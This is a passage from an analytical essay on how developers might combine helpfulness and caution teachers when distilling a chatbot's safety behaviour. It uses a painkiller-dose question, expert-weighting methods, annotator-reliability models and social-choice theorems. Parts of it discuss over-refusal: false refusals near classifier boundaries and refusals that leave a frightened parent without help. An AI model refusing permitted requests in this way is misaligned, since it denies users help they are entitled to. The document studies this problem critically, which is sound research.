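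A similar problem could arise with careful, partial answers. A student that either answers in full or refuses will rarely write anything like B, so its teachers will have few chances to correct details such as what to tell a poison centre.

### The painkiller question

Beam's routing doesn't test the conflict between helpfulness and caution, because a question about doses would go to the alignment expert whether Reflection filed it under conversation or safety. The conflict has to be settled earlier, in that expert's training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* explains that during this training, a judge scores safety tasks by a label on the request. Answering passes if the label is "harmless", while refusing or redirecting fails. The reverse holds if the label is "harmful". A judge that classified B as redirecting would therefore fail it under "harmless" and pass the same wording under "harmful".

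*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to routing between the two values. The teacher is a frozen copy of the student, given an extra instruction that steers it towards refusing if the prompt is labelled harmful and towards helping if it is labelled benign. The student sees only the prompt. On five models, this balanced safety and reasoning ability better than training on safe answers the model had written in advance.

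Suppose a classifier estimates the chance that the person asking about doses means harm, and sends the question to the caution teacher if that chance is above 50%. A rewording that moves the estimate from 49% to 51% then changes the target for A from 70% to 2%. The target for B stays at 28% either way, because routing gives no extra weight to an answer that both teachers accept.

Choosing 50% is a value judgment that giving the figures to one dangerous person is as bad as refusing one harmless person. A developer who thinks the first mistake is nine times as bad should send the question to the caution teacher whenever the chance of danger is above 10%.

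Users will notice the jump only if the student can learn where the boundary is. If the classifier sends nearly identical questions to different teachers, half to each, the student can't tell them apart and settles on the logarithmic pool, which gives B 54%. If the student can see the boundary, its behaviour changes there as abruptly as the label does. Fu and colleagues found that their instructed teacher differed from the original model mostly in the first ten tokens of an answer, especially in openings like "Sure" and "Certainly", so a slight change at the start can determine the rest of the answer.

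Existing models' behavior does change abruptly near such boundaries. Uppaal and colleagues wrote four paraphrases of each of their ambiguous prompts and found that small changes in wording often switched a model between safe and unsafe answers. They tested finished models that had been trained in many different ways, so the result doesn't show that routing was the cause. Yuan and colleagues cite this kind of brittleness as a reason to judge the answer instead of sorting the request.

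Carefully chosen examples can make the boundary more accurate. *Safety for Whom?* trained a model on pairs of prompts about the same event or institution, one asking for a factual explanation and the other for propaganda. This sharply reduced false refusals near the boundary, while refusals of harmful political requests stayed high. The method works because people can agree on how to label each prompt, but the two teachers would label the dose question differently.

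### Asking both teachers

The alternative is to let both teachers score the student's answers when a prompt belongs to both. *Distill What You Trust* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with skills, giving a 3-billion-parameter student teachers in mathematics, coding and instruction following. In one training set, each prompt needed a single skill. In the other, most prompts needed two, such as a mathematics problem with rules about format. The paper compared equal weights for all teachers with weights that changed from token to token. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks. The student's average before training was 24.89.

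| Who scores the answer | Single-skill prompts | Mostly mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One teacher, chosen by label | 30.18 | not tested |
| All teachers, equal weights | 27.95 | 27.65 |
| All teachers, weights set at each token | 30.04 | 30.41 |

Sun and colleagues didn't test routing on the mixed prompts because those had no single correct label. The token weights depend on how far each teacher's probabilities have moved from those of the shared starting model, relative to that teacher's usual movement. This makes sense for skills, because a specialist's training changes it most in its own domain. But this weighting can't settle the painkiller question. If both teachers had started from an even policy, they would have moved equally far in opposite directions. If their usual movements were also equal, they would get equal weights, which again leads to the logarithmic pool.

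Some methods assign each question to one teacher but adjust the training when other teachers disagree. In *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), training raises a token's probability if every teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and lowers it if every teacher gives it a lower one. If the teachers conflict, training follows the assigned teacher only where the others don't strongly disagree. For the even student, the teachers disagree too much on A and C for the rule to update either. Both teachers give B 28%, less than the student's 33%, so training lowers B. The student ends up at 36%, 28% and 36%, the same as the linear pool. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) gives less weight to tokens on which the teachers disagree, and reports better averages in mathematics, medicine and coding. But when teachers disagree about values, the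 tokens they dispute are the ones where training has to settle how to combine those values.

Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, choose the teacher after seeing the student's answer. The developer ranks the requirements, and the teacher for the highest-ranked requirement that the answer fails corrects it. If safety ranks first, a full answer to the dose question goes to the caution teacher and a refusal goes to the helpfulness teacher. If B passes both checks, neither teacher corrects it. The method also removes any part of a lower-ranked teacher's correction that opposes a higher-ranked teacher. When the even student refuses, the helpfulness teacher would normally pull it towards A. The caution teacher opposes that shift but not a shift towards B, so with the paper's settings the target becomes 20% for A, 67% for B and 13% for C.

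The experiments were in mathematics, and the ranked requirements were correct answers, sound reasoning and brevity. With four specialists, the student kept about 90% of the gains in accuracy and correct reasoning, compared with about 57% for the next best method. Ranking safety above helpfulness would be a stronger commitment than ranking correctness above brevity, and people would disagree about it more.

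None of these experiments sets a helpfulness teacher against a caution teacher on the same prompt. Shi and colleagues came closest when they combined a preference model with a safety model, but they didn't compare the result with routing. Nobody seems to have taken questions like the one about doses, trained one student with both teachers scoring its answers and another with a classifier choosing between the teachers, and compared how the two students behave.

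## Weighting teachers by their track record

All the pooling rules need weights, but they don't specify how to choose them. One natural approach is to give more weight to teachers whose judgments have proved right. Risk analysts have done this with experts since the late 1980s, using a method that Roger Cooke and colleagues developed at Delft University of Technology. Governments and companies have used it on questions about ice sheets, volcanoes and food poisoning. The method works only for quantities that have a true value, which limits its use in settling disputes between teachers.

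### Cooke's classical model

In what Cooke calls the classical model, an analyst asks experts about things nobody yet knows, such as how much an ice sheet will add to sea level. The analyst also asks them test questions from the same field, usually about ten. The experts don't know the answers to these, but the analyst does or soon will.

The expert answers each question with three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

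Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain how the analyst turns the answers into weights. The calibration score compares p with s, the shares of the true values that fell in each interval. With N test questions, the analyst calculates

2N · KL(s ‖ p) = 2N Σ sₖ log( sₖ / pₖ ).

If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, this statistic roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value for the hypothesis that the expert's probabilities are right, which is the probability that a value drawn from this distribution is at least as large as the one observed. A score near zero means that an expert whose probabilities were right would rarely match the outcomes this poorly by chance.

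An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful, so a second score rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that covers every expert's numbers and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. If interval k takes up a share rₖ of that range, the information score is

Σ pₖ log( pₖ / rₖ ),

averaged over the questions. It is zero for an expert who spreads probability evenly over the range.

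An expert's weight is proportional to calibration × information if the calibration score reaches a cutoff α, and is zero otherwise. The analyst rescales the weights to sum to one and uses them in a linear pool. Calibration dominates the product because calibration scores often vary by several orders of magnitude within a panel, while information scores typically vary by a factor of less than three.

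Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, explains that with the cutoff, experts can maximize their expected long-run score only by stating what they believe. The theory requires a cutoff but doesn't determine its value. Some analysts choose the cutoff that gives the pooled forecast the best score on the test questions, which typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. Others use 0.05 or 0.01, or set the cutoff low enough to include everyone.

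### Two experts and ten questions

Suppose a toxicologist and a pharmacist each answer ten questions about percentages, such as the share of painkiller overdoses that damage the liver. To keep the arithmetic simple, both give a median of 50 every time. The toxicologist's low and high values are always 30 and 70, and the pharmacist's are always 40 and 60. The analyst uses a range from 0 to 100.

| | Toxicologist | Pharmacist |
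|---|---|---|
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Test statistic | 1.50 | 15.01 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Weight with no cutoff | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Weight with a cutoff of 0.05 | 100% | 0% |

The toxicologist's statistic is 20 × (0.1 log 2 + 0.4 log 0.889 + 0.5 log 1.111), or 1.50. A chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds that 68% of the time. Six of the ten true values fell outside the pharmacist's ranges. If they had really been 90% ranges, six or more misses would happen about once in 7,000 tests.

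The same ten true values can produce both columns because the two experts differ only in how sure they claim to be. The pharmacist's medians are as good as the toxicologist's, and doubling the width of the pharmacist's ranges would have given the two experts equal weight. The method therefore penalizes overconfidence severely. That suits an analyst who needs to know how uncertain a quantity is, but it would be a strange way to choose between two people's best guesses.

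Small differences between good scores mean little. With ten questions, the highest possible calibration score is 0.83, because a perfect score would require half a true value to fall in an interval. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who give identical 90% ranges, one of whom also gets four medians exactly right. That expert scores 0.39 and the other scores 0.83, because a true value equal to the median counts as falling in the interval below it. Very low scores are more informative, and 73% of the 322 experts in studies before 2006 scored below 0.05.

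A simpler method would score each forecast separately and add up the scores. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, argues against this with two imaginary weather forecasters who each forecast rain 100 times at each of ten probabilities from 5% to 95%. One is perfectly calibrated. For the other, it always rains when the forecast is above 50% and never rains when it is below. The usual quadratic score gives the badly calibrated forecaster the better score, 0.835 against 0.665.

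Cooke regards this as a fault in the score. But anyone who knew the second forecaster's habits could predict every day's weather, so the quadratic score measures something valuable. The classical model is the better choice if people will take the experts' probabilities at face value. The argument for it is weaker if a developer can correct a teacher's probabilities before using them.

### Whether the weights help on new questions

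Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. They scored each weighted combination as if it were a single expert, multiplying its calibration by its information. Performance weights scored higher in 32 of the 33 studies, and their score was typically 3.4 times that of equal weights. The comparison was in-sample, which gave performance weights an advantage because the same questions were used to set the weights and to judge them.

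Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, raised this objection in 2008. He removed one test question at a time, set the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies, and a result that good would happen by chance about one time in five.

Cooke replied that removing single questions is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin lands heads 80% of the time and another says 20%, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. Weighting the experts by how well they predicted the tosses gives them equal weights and a pooled forecast of 50%. If we remove one tail to test the pool on, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and the pool gives tails only 32%. The same thing happens with every toss, so over ten tosses the method looks about a hundred times worse than it is.

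Cooke instead split the test questions of 13 larger studies in half and used each half to set weights that were tested on the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. If the two methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, 20 or more wins would happen about once in 200 tries. Cooke gives a probability of 0.0012, which is the figure for 21 or more. The comparisons aren't fully independent, since the two from each study used the same experts.

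Colson and Cooke later tested every possible split of the questions in their 33 studies. When 80% of the questions set the weights, performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 studies. Averaged over splits of all sizes, they scored higher in 23. Their typical score was 1.4 times that of equal weights, compared with 3.4 times when the same questions were used to set and test the weights.

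On new questions, the advantage of performance weighting came entirely from narrower ranges. When 80% of the questions were used to set the weights, the performance-weighted pools scored about twice as high on information as the equally weighted ones, but only about three-quarters as high on calibration. Colson and Cooke consider that loss small because calibration scores usually differ by far more. Someone who mainly fears overconfidence might still prefer equal weights. The test also uses the method's own measure of success. Eggstaff and colleagues applied a different measure to an older set of studies and found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of out-of-sample predictions.

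Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, analyzed 49 studies with 526 experts and 6,761 forecasts. The median calibration score was 0.29 with equal weights and 0.55 with performance weights at the best cutoff. The median information score rose from 0.49 to 1.00. These figures are also in-sample.

Nane and Cooke also tested whether some experts are really better than others or were just lucky. They shuffled each panel's answers among its experts 1,000 times, which removes any lasting difference between people. In 42 of the 49 studies, the experts' average calibration score was higher than in the typical shuffled panel. Noise alone would have produced this result in about half the studies. Cooke estimates from an analysis of 58 studies that the differences may still be noise in a fifth to a quarter of them.

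Even real differences between experts can be small compared with differences between questions. In a study of ice sheets, Nane and Cooke found that the choice of question explained 55% of the variation in where the true values fell within the experts' distributions, while the choice of expert explained less than 2%. A developer who tests a teacher on only a handful of questions can therefore easily misjudge it.

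### Learning weights as outcomes arrive

The classical model sets the weights from a single test. If outcomes keep arriving, a developer can adjust the weights after each one. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) shows how to do this for the logarithmic pool. In each of T rounds, an algorithm sets the weights, the experts give their forecasts, and some outcome j happens. The loss is −log p̃(j), where p̃ is the pooled forecast. The algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed weights in hindsight.

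Neyman and Roughgarden prove that the expected regret grows no faster than √T · log T, up to a constant. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the algorithm does about as well as if it had known the best weights from the start. After each round, it adjusts the weights against the gradient of the loss, which for expert k is

Σ p̃(y) log pₖ(y) − log pₖ(j).

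An expert gains weight relative to the others if this number is lower than theirs. (The algorithm applies the step to a power of each weight instead of to the weight itself.)

Suppose two reviewers forecast whether an answer will lead to harm, one at 10% and the other at 40%. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives 21%. The gradients differ by 1.41 in favour of the reviewer who said 40% if harm follows, and by 0.38 in favour of the other if it doesn't. If harm follows in 21% of such cases, these effects cancel out on average and equal weights are already the best choice.

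The proof requires the experts to be calibrated, because a logarithmic pool lets any expert nearly veto an outcome. Suppose that in a run of 100 rounds, an expert with half the weight gives the outcome of the first round a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, while the other expert gives it 0.5. The pool's loss is about 50, while the second expert's is only 0.7. If the second expert then predicts the other 99 outcomes perfectly, the algorithm cannot make up the difference. In a longer run, the first expert could give an even smaller probability, so the average regret need not shrink. Calibration makes such large losses rare, since events to which a calibrated expert gives one chance in a thousand happen only one time in a thousand.

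Neyman and Roughgarden's result still holds under a slightly weaker condition, that no expert understates the probability of an outcome by more than a fixed factor. Given how many of Cooke's experts were overconfident, a developer can't assume that people will meet even this weaker condition.

The guarantee also requires very small steps. With two experts, two possible outcomes and 10,000 rounds, the paper's step size is about 0.00003, which would typically move the weights by only a few percentage points over the whole run. A developer who wanted the weights to respond within a few hundred rounds would need larger steps, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

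### What a developer can check

These methods all score forecasts, and a teacher's policy is not a forecast. But the teacher has reasons for the policy, and a developer can check some of those reasons.

Facts already on record are the easiest to check. If a teacher approves an answer that gets the toxic dose wrong, the developer can find the error using a pharmacology reference. The developer can also often find out whether an answer worked, for instance by running the code or asking the user whether the problem is solved. Harm is much harder to check, because the developer rarely hears what users do after the conversation and serious harm is rare. If one answer in 1,000 leads to harm, 900 answers will produce about one case. At twice the risk, they will produce about two, which is too small a difference to show which teacher's estimate was better.

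A refusal makes the problem worse because nobody sees what would have happened if the model had answered. Suppose 1,000 users ask about dangerous doses, and 100 of the conversations contain warning signs. A caution teacher estimates the risk of harm at 10% for those 100 and 0.1% for the rest. A helpfulness teacher estimates it at 0.1% for everyone. If the model refuses the 100 and answers the other 900, the developer can check only the forecasts on which the two teachers agree. Both teachers then get the same score, regardless of how many of the 100 would have come to harm.

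Refusals can cause harm too. A frightened parent may give up instead of ringing a poison centre, and the developer is unlikely to hear about it. The developer also will not know if a refusal made no difference because the user found the figure elsewhere.

One remedy is to answer a random sample of the requests that the model would normally refuse. This is reasonable for requests that merely sound dangerous, but not for requests from users who may be suicidal. For those requests, a developer would have to rely on clinicians' reviews of past cases or on poison centres' records, which describe people who differ in many ways from a chatbot's users.

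A developer could still apply the classical model to teachers by asking them for forecasts as well as preferences. Each teacher might estimate what share of adults who take a given dose need hospital treatment, or how many people who ask about doses have a child in danger. Teachers who do well on these test questions would get more weight on similar factual questions. The test questions have to closely match the ones the weights will be used for. Hanea and Nane see no reason to expect skill at one kind of task to carry over to another, and they cite two studies in which experts who were good at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. A teacher who knows a lot about toxicology may be no better than others at telling which users are lying.

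The developer should apply weights from such a test only to the teachers' forecasts. If the helpfulness teacher estimates toxic doses more accurately, the developer should use that teacher's figures but keep the same weights on the two values.

### Inferring reliability from agreement

Developers often have no test questions, only labels that several people gave to the same items. Dawid and Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate each person's accuracy without knowing any of the answers. Their method treats each item's true label as unknown and gives each labeller a table of error rates, with an entry for how often that person would choose each label given each possible true label. It then repeats two steps until the estimates stop changing.

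1. Estimate the true labels, relying more on people with low error rates.
2. Re-estimate each person's error rates by comparing their labels with the estimated truth.

Researchers still use this method, often starting it from a majority vote. *DialToM* (2026), a test of how well language models predict the course of a conversation, used it to determine the correct answers. A later method called MACE works similarly but gives each labeller a single competence score, the probability that the person knows the answer instead of guessing. *Wisdom of Instruction-Tuned Language Model Crowds. Exploring Model Label Variation* (2023) cites evidence that these scores correlate strongly with people's real proficiency, and that MACE's labels are usually more accurate than those from a majority vote.

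These methods work when there is one right answer, most people do better than chance, and they make their mistakes independently. Two people who both know a fact will then agree more often than two people who are guessing, so agreement is evidence of knowledge.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021) apply a similar idea to teachers who call a learner's actions right or wrong. They estimate each teacher's consistency C, the probability that a verdict is correct. A verdict for one action over another multiplies the odds of the first against the second by C/(1 − C). A teacher with C = 0.9 multiplies the odds by 9, and one with C = 0.5 leaves them unchanged.

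They tested the method on a small version of Pac-Man with eight simulated teachers, whose consistency ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 and who each gave feedback 20% of the time. The consistency estimates converged on the true values for all eight, and the learner improved faster than one that assumed a consistency of 0.8 for everyone. A teacher with a consistency of 0.2 was about as useful as one with 0.8, because the method can reverse the verdicts of a teacher it estimates to be usually wrong.

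Because Pac-Man has a score, this method could use the learner's own experience of winning and losing points, as well as agreement among the teachers, to help judge which actions are good and therefore which teachers are right. A learner would not have this evidence in a conversation about painkillers, which has no such score.

### Seven helpfulness teachers and three caution teachers

Suppose ten teachers label 100 answers as acceptable or unacceptable. They all agree that 30 of the answers are acceptable and 30 are unacceptable. The other 40 resemble the full answer to the dose question. Seven helpfulness teachers consider these acceptable, and three caution teachers don't. All ten are equally careful, and each gives a label they didn't intend 5% of the time.

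A Dawid–Skene model with one accuracy figure per teacher starts from the majority's labels, which on the 40 disputed answers are almost always those of the helpfulness teachers. Each helpfulness teacher matches these labels 95% of the time. Each of the three caution teachers matches them on 95% of the 60 agreed answers but only 5% of the disputed ones, or 59% overall, so the model rates these careful teachers as little better than guessers. The next round relies on the helpfulness teachers even more, so the estimates stay at these levels.

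In this model, a label from a teacher with accuracy c adds log( c / (1 − c) ) to the log odds. This is 2.94 for each helpfulness teacher and 0.36 for each caution teacher, so one helpfulness teacher outweighs all three caution teachers combined.

The result can be worse for the minority than a simple vote. Suppose three of the helpfulness teachers and all three caution teachers find a new answer unacceptable. The answer loses the vote six to four. But the model, starting from even odds, gives it an 86% chance of being acceptable, because the other four helpfulness teachers outweigh those three and the caution teachers have almost no weight.

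A full table of error rates doesn't solve this. Caution teachers object to 56% of the answers that the model classifies as acceptable. The model therefore treats their objections as weak evidence and their approvals as strong evidence, which discounts the judgments the developer hired them to make.

If 60 of the 100 answers were disputed instead of 40, the caution teachers' estimated accuracy would fall to 41%. A model that allows accuracies below one half would then reverse their labels, so their objection to an answer would count in its favour. The Pac-Man method does this with teachers who are usually wrong. MACE avoids it because its lowest possible rating for a teacher is that they are guessing.

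Collecting more labels only increases the model's confidence in the same mistake. Its estimate of a teacher's accuracy depends on how many people the developer hired for each brief. With seven caution teachers and three helpfulness teachers, the model would instead rate the helpfulness teachers as unreliable, even though no teacher's knowledge or care had changed.

### Tests on safety labels

Recent work on training language models still uses this approach. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates annotators' reliability from their conflicting preferences and gives the preferences it rates as reliable more weight in training. It assumes that "a latent true preference exists" behind the conflicting labels, and it applies the method even to controversial and subjective topics. If the annotators disagree about values, the method therefore rates those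 who hold the minority's values as unreliable.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions whether combining people's labels recovers a true signal, and whether each label expresses a preference at all. Some people answer without having a real view, so a developer who treats every dissenting label as an expression of values will preserve some noise.

Evidence from safety labels shows that majorities do override consistent minority views. Oesterling and colleagues also learned rules for whole demographic groups and compared them with rules learned from the majority's labels. The rules accounted for a sizeable share of the conversations that a group considered harmful but the majority didn't, especially for minority groups. Random slips wouldn't follow such rules. Their data are part of a collection of over 2.5 million ratings, but *DICES Dataset* (2023), which describes the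 collection, says that more work is needed to separate sincere differences from rater error.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied posts that people had labelled as hateful or merely offensive. Its results suggest that training on the majority's label makes models overconfident on the posts where confidence is least justified. The paper acknowledges that it tested only the boundary between hateful and offensive, in one dataset and with one family of models. It also acknowledges that with only three people labelling each post, a two-to-one split may just mean that one of them misread it.

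A better model, *NUTMEG* (2025), allows the right label to differ between groups, so a labeller can disagree with the majority without being rated less competent. In simulations where the minority supplied only a quarter as much data as the majority, it recovered most of the true labels for both groups. Its estimates of individual competence correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE. The labels it recovered for the minority were still less accurate than those for the majority, and they became about 4% less accurate as the share of careless labels rose from zero to 25%. When a group has few people, the model has trouble distinguishing a shared view from mistakes that happen to match.

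In the example of seven and three, a developer who knows who gave each label can see the difference without a special model. Two teachers from the same group, whether caution or helpfulness, agree on 90.5% of the answers, while a caution teacher and a helpfulness teacher agree on 58%. If the caution teachers were guessing and were right 59% of the time, they would agree with each other on only 52%. Estimating accuracy within each group gives 95% for all ten teachers, and would still identify any teacher who was careless by their own group's standard.

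Teachers in a group may agree closely because they share a mistake rather than a value. All three caution teachers might believe that the drug is twice as toxic as it is, and test questions about the drug would reveal that error. If the caution teachers do as well on those questions as the helpfulness teachers and still object to the 40 answers, we can't use either group's track record to decide how much the objection should count.

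## Choosing the weight between values

Suppose the two teachers agree on all the facts about painkiller doses. Both predict that for every person who uses the full answer to do harm, 50 will act sooner in an emergency. The helpfulness teacher gives one such harm the same weight as 20 such benefits, so it would answer. The caution teacher gives it the same weight as 200, so it would refuse. Because their forecasts are identical, they will always be equally accurate, and we can't use accuracy to choose between them. New facts could still lead them to the same decision. If the true figure were 300 benefits for each harm, both would answer, and if it were 10, both would refuse. Between 20 and 200, the decision depends on how much weight each value gets.

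The usual way of fitting reward models doesn't address this choice. Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, points out that it treats people's comparisons as noisy estimates of one shared truth, which is the wrong model when people have different priorities. The comparisons do contain noise, but removing it can change which values the learner picks up. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that inconsistent annotators in two datasets lean in a particular direction. Dropping the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, so a developer who filters for quality may also change the weight on caution.

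### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding up people's values with fixed weights comes from the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It has three premises. Each person ranks gambles by expected utility, where a utility is a number for how good that person thinks an outcome is. The group ranks gambles by an expected utility of its own. And if every person is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group, a condition known as Pareto indifference. Mongin (1994) gives the conclusion as

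u = Σ aₖuₖ + b,

where u is the group's utility, uₖ is person k's utility, and the aₖ and b are constants.

The proof is short. By Pareto indifference, the group's utility for a gamble can depend only on the list x of the members' expected utilities, so we can write it as F(x). Now take one gamble with the list x and another with the list y, and play the first with probability t and the second otherwise. The members' expected utilities are then tx + (1 − t)y, and the group's is tF(x) + (1 − t)F(y). So

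F(tx + (1 − t)y) = tF(x) + (1 − t)F(y),

and any function with this property is a weighted sum plus a constant. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* derives this theorem and the case for linear pooling from a single abstract result. Pareto indifference alone would allow negative weights, and stronger versions of the condition rule them out.

Harsanyi's approach gives scores a more precise meaning than comparisons do. In the exploit example, the helpfulness teacher scored working code at 10, the outline at 4 and a refusal at 0. If these scores are utilities, the teacher is indifferent between the outline and a gamble with a 40% chance of working code and a 60% chance of a refusal. A developer can ask about such gambles and use the answers to determine how far apart the scores are.

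Reading the scores this way also strengthens the case for a coin toss between code and refusal, because both teachers would prefer the toss to the outline. A developer who insists on the outline has to override that shared preference and so give up part of Harsanyi's framework.

The theorem doesn't supply the weights or fix the units of each teacher's utilities. As with reward scores, the units are arbitrary, because multiplying all of a teacher's utilities by ten changes none of that teacher's choices between gambles. We could set each teacher's worst answer to 0 and best to 1, but then a teacher who barely cares which answer the user gets would count as much as one who thinks a life depends on it.

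### When the teachers also disagree about facts

Harsanyi's proof assumes that everyone faces the same gambles. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) explains that this requires people to agree on the probabilities. If they don't, the obvious extension is to average their beliefs and their values separately, then choose the option with the highest expected value. This can lead the group to reject something that every member wants.

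Suppose the company proposes to retrain its model on new dose questions. The retraining makes the model more forthcoming in state 1 and more cautious in state 2. Leaving the model alone is worth 0 to both teachers.

| | Chance of state 1 | Value in state 1 | Value in state 2 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness teacher | 0.9 | +1 | −3 | +0.6 |
| Caution teacher | 0.1 | −3 | +1 | +0.6 |
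| Averaged beliefs and values | 0.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Both teachers support the retraining, each expecting the outcome they prefer, but the averaged group opposes it. Pooling the beliefs differently wouldn't change this, because the averaged value is −1 in both states.

Unequal weights on the values help only if they are very unequal. The group approves only if one teacher has more than 81% of the weight on values and the pooled belief is close to that teacher's. If the loss is −8.9 instead of −3, each teacher still expects a gain of 0.01, but the group approves only if one teacher has about 99.9% of the weight on values and nearly all the weight on beliefs. A rule that respects every agreement of this kind therefore has to let one teacher decide.

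Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved a general version in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs and its values only on the members' values, that the group adopts any belief all the members share, and that it never chooses an option when every member prefers another. Under these conditions, one person's beliefs must become the group's. Mongin (2015) describes a related theorem of his own in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. If the group must respect unanimous strict preferences, one member dictates its beliefs or its values, and a stronger version of the requirement leads to a contradiction.

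The problem remains when people hold a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) studies such groups under two conditions: society follows unanimous preferences, and it prefers one option to another only if some member does. Society can then respect everybody's preferences only if all members share one set of exact probabilities.

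### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin answers that the group has no duty to respect such an agreement. He calls it spurious unanimity, because the members reach the same preference for contradictory reasons. In his example, the people of a small country all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some are glad because they expect it to end their old way of life, while others love that way of life and expect the bridge not to change it. An outside body that wants to act on the people's reasons cannot do so, because the two sets of reasons conflict.

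This seems right for the retraining. Only one teacher can be right about its effect, and the other will lose three times as much as that teacher gains. Both would probably withdraw their support if they compared forecasts.

Gilboa and colleagues make the same point with an example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1 and dying at −5, and each agrees only because he is at least 85% sure of winning. Gilboa and colleagues therefore require the group to be indifferent between two options when every member is, but only if the members all agree on the options' probabilities. They prove that this weaker condition holds exactly when the group's beliefs and its values are both weighted sums of the members'. So a developer can average both the teachers' beliefs and their values after all, using weights that still have to be chosen, but the result will sometimes reject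 what every teacher wants.

Averaging beliefs arithmetically can also leave a group unable to stick to a plan, as *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows with a variant of the duel. The first gentleman fears death as before, but the second values winning at 1 and doesn't mind dying. They then learn that the second man has no superior weapon. If the group averages both beliefs and values arithmetically, its expected value for the duel is −0.75 before the news. If the group updated its own beliefs by Bayes' rule, the figure would rise to +0.08 and the group would favour the duel. If the two men instead update first and the group then averages their new beliefs, the figure is −0.19 and the group still opposes the duel.

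If we average the beliefs geometrically, both routes give +0.01. Dietrich proves that, under modest conditions, adding values and multiplying beliefs is the only way for a group to maximise expected utility and update by Bayes' rule. His formula has separate weights for values and beliefs, so we can use track records to set the belief weights without changing the value weights.

Pooled beliefs can be misleading even when everyone agrees. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, from which two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Each then reports the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even. If 10% of the balls are white, someone who has drawn a white ball reports 10%, because the number is even only if the other ball is white too. If both report 10%, an observer can infer that both drew white, so the number is certainly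 even. Yet both the linear and the logarithmic pool would give 10%. Teachers should therefore share their evidence before anyone pools their forecasts.

### Giving better forecasters more say over values

The group can respect the teachers' agreement on the retraining by letting each teacher judge by their own beliefs and then averaging the results, which gives +0.6, instead of building one set of beliefs and one set of values. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) works out what this implies for a machine that serves two people over time, and Critch, Desai and Russell developed the approach further in 2018.

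Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, begin with the requirement that no other policy would be better for one person, by that person's own beliefs, without being worse for the other by theirs. Every policy that meets it maximises

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some weights w₁ and w₂, where Eₖ is the average according to person k's beliefs. After the machine observes something, it has to multiply each weight by the probability that the person gave to that observation. The person who predicted better gains weight.

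In their example, Alice and Bob are to share a cake. Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, and each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. Giving all of it to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green gives each an expected 27 by their own beliefs, so both prefer this arrangement. A machine with fixed weights can't carry it out, because the colour doesn't affect how much either of them values the cake. If the weights start equal but can shift, they change to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob when the cake turns out to be red, so Alice gets it all.

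If people have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's fixed sum. If their beliefs differ, whoever forecasts even slightly better eventually gets nearly all the weight. Suppose one teacher gives each of 200 events a 60% chance, the other gives each 50%, and 120 of them happen. The first teacher's weight then grows from one half to 98%, including on questions of value.

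This is hard to accept as a way of training a chatbot, because a teacher who is right about how often users lie may still be wrong about how much a lie matters. A supporter can reply that the shift only settles a bet that both sides wanted to make, and isn't meant to reward wisdom. But they wanted the bet because they held contradictory beliefs, so Mongin's objection applies too. Whatever colour the cake is, Alice and Bob end up with a total of 30 when they could have had 40.

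Critch and Russell also assume that the two people know each other's beliefs and still disagree, an assumption they call critical. Most teams of teachers would exchange evidence first, which might remove much of their disagreement. The approach suits companies or states that negotiate over a shared machine, because either side can walk away and each is risking its own interests. But a caution teacher represents people who might be hurt, and they haven't agreed to lose protection if the teacher forecasts badly.

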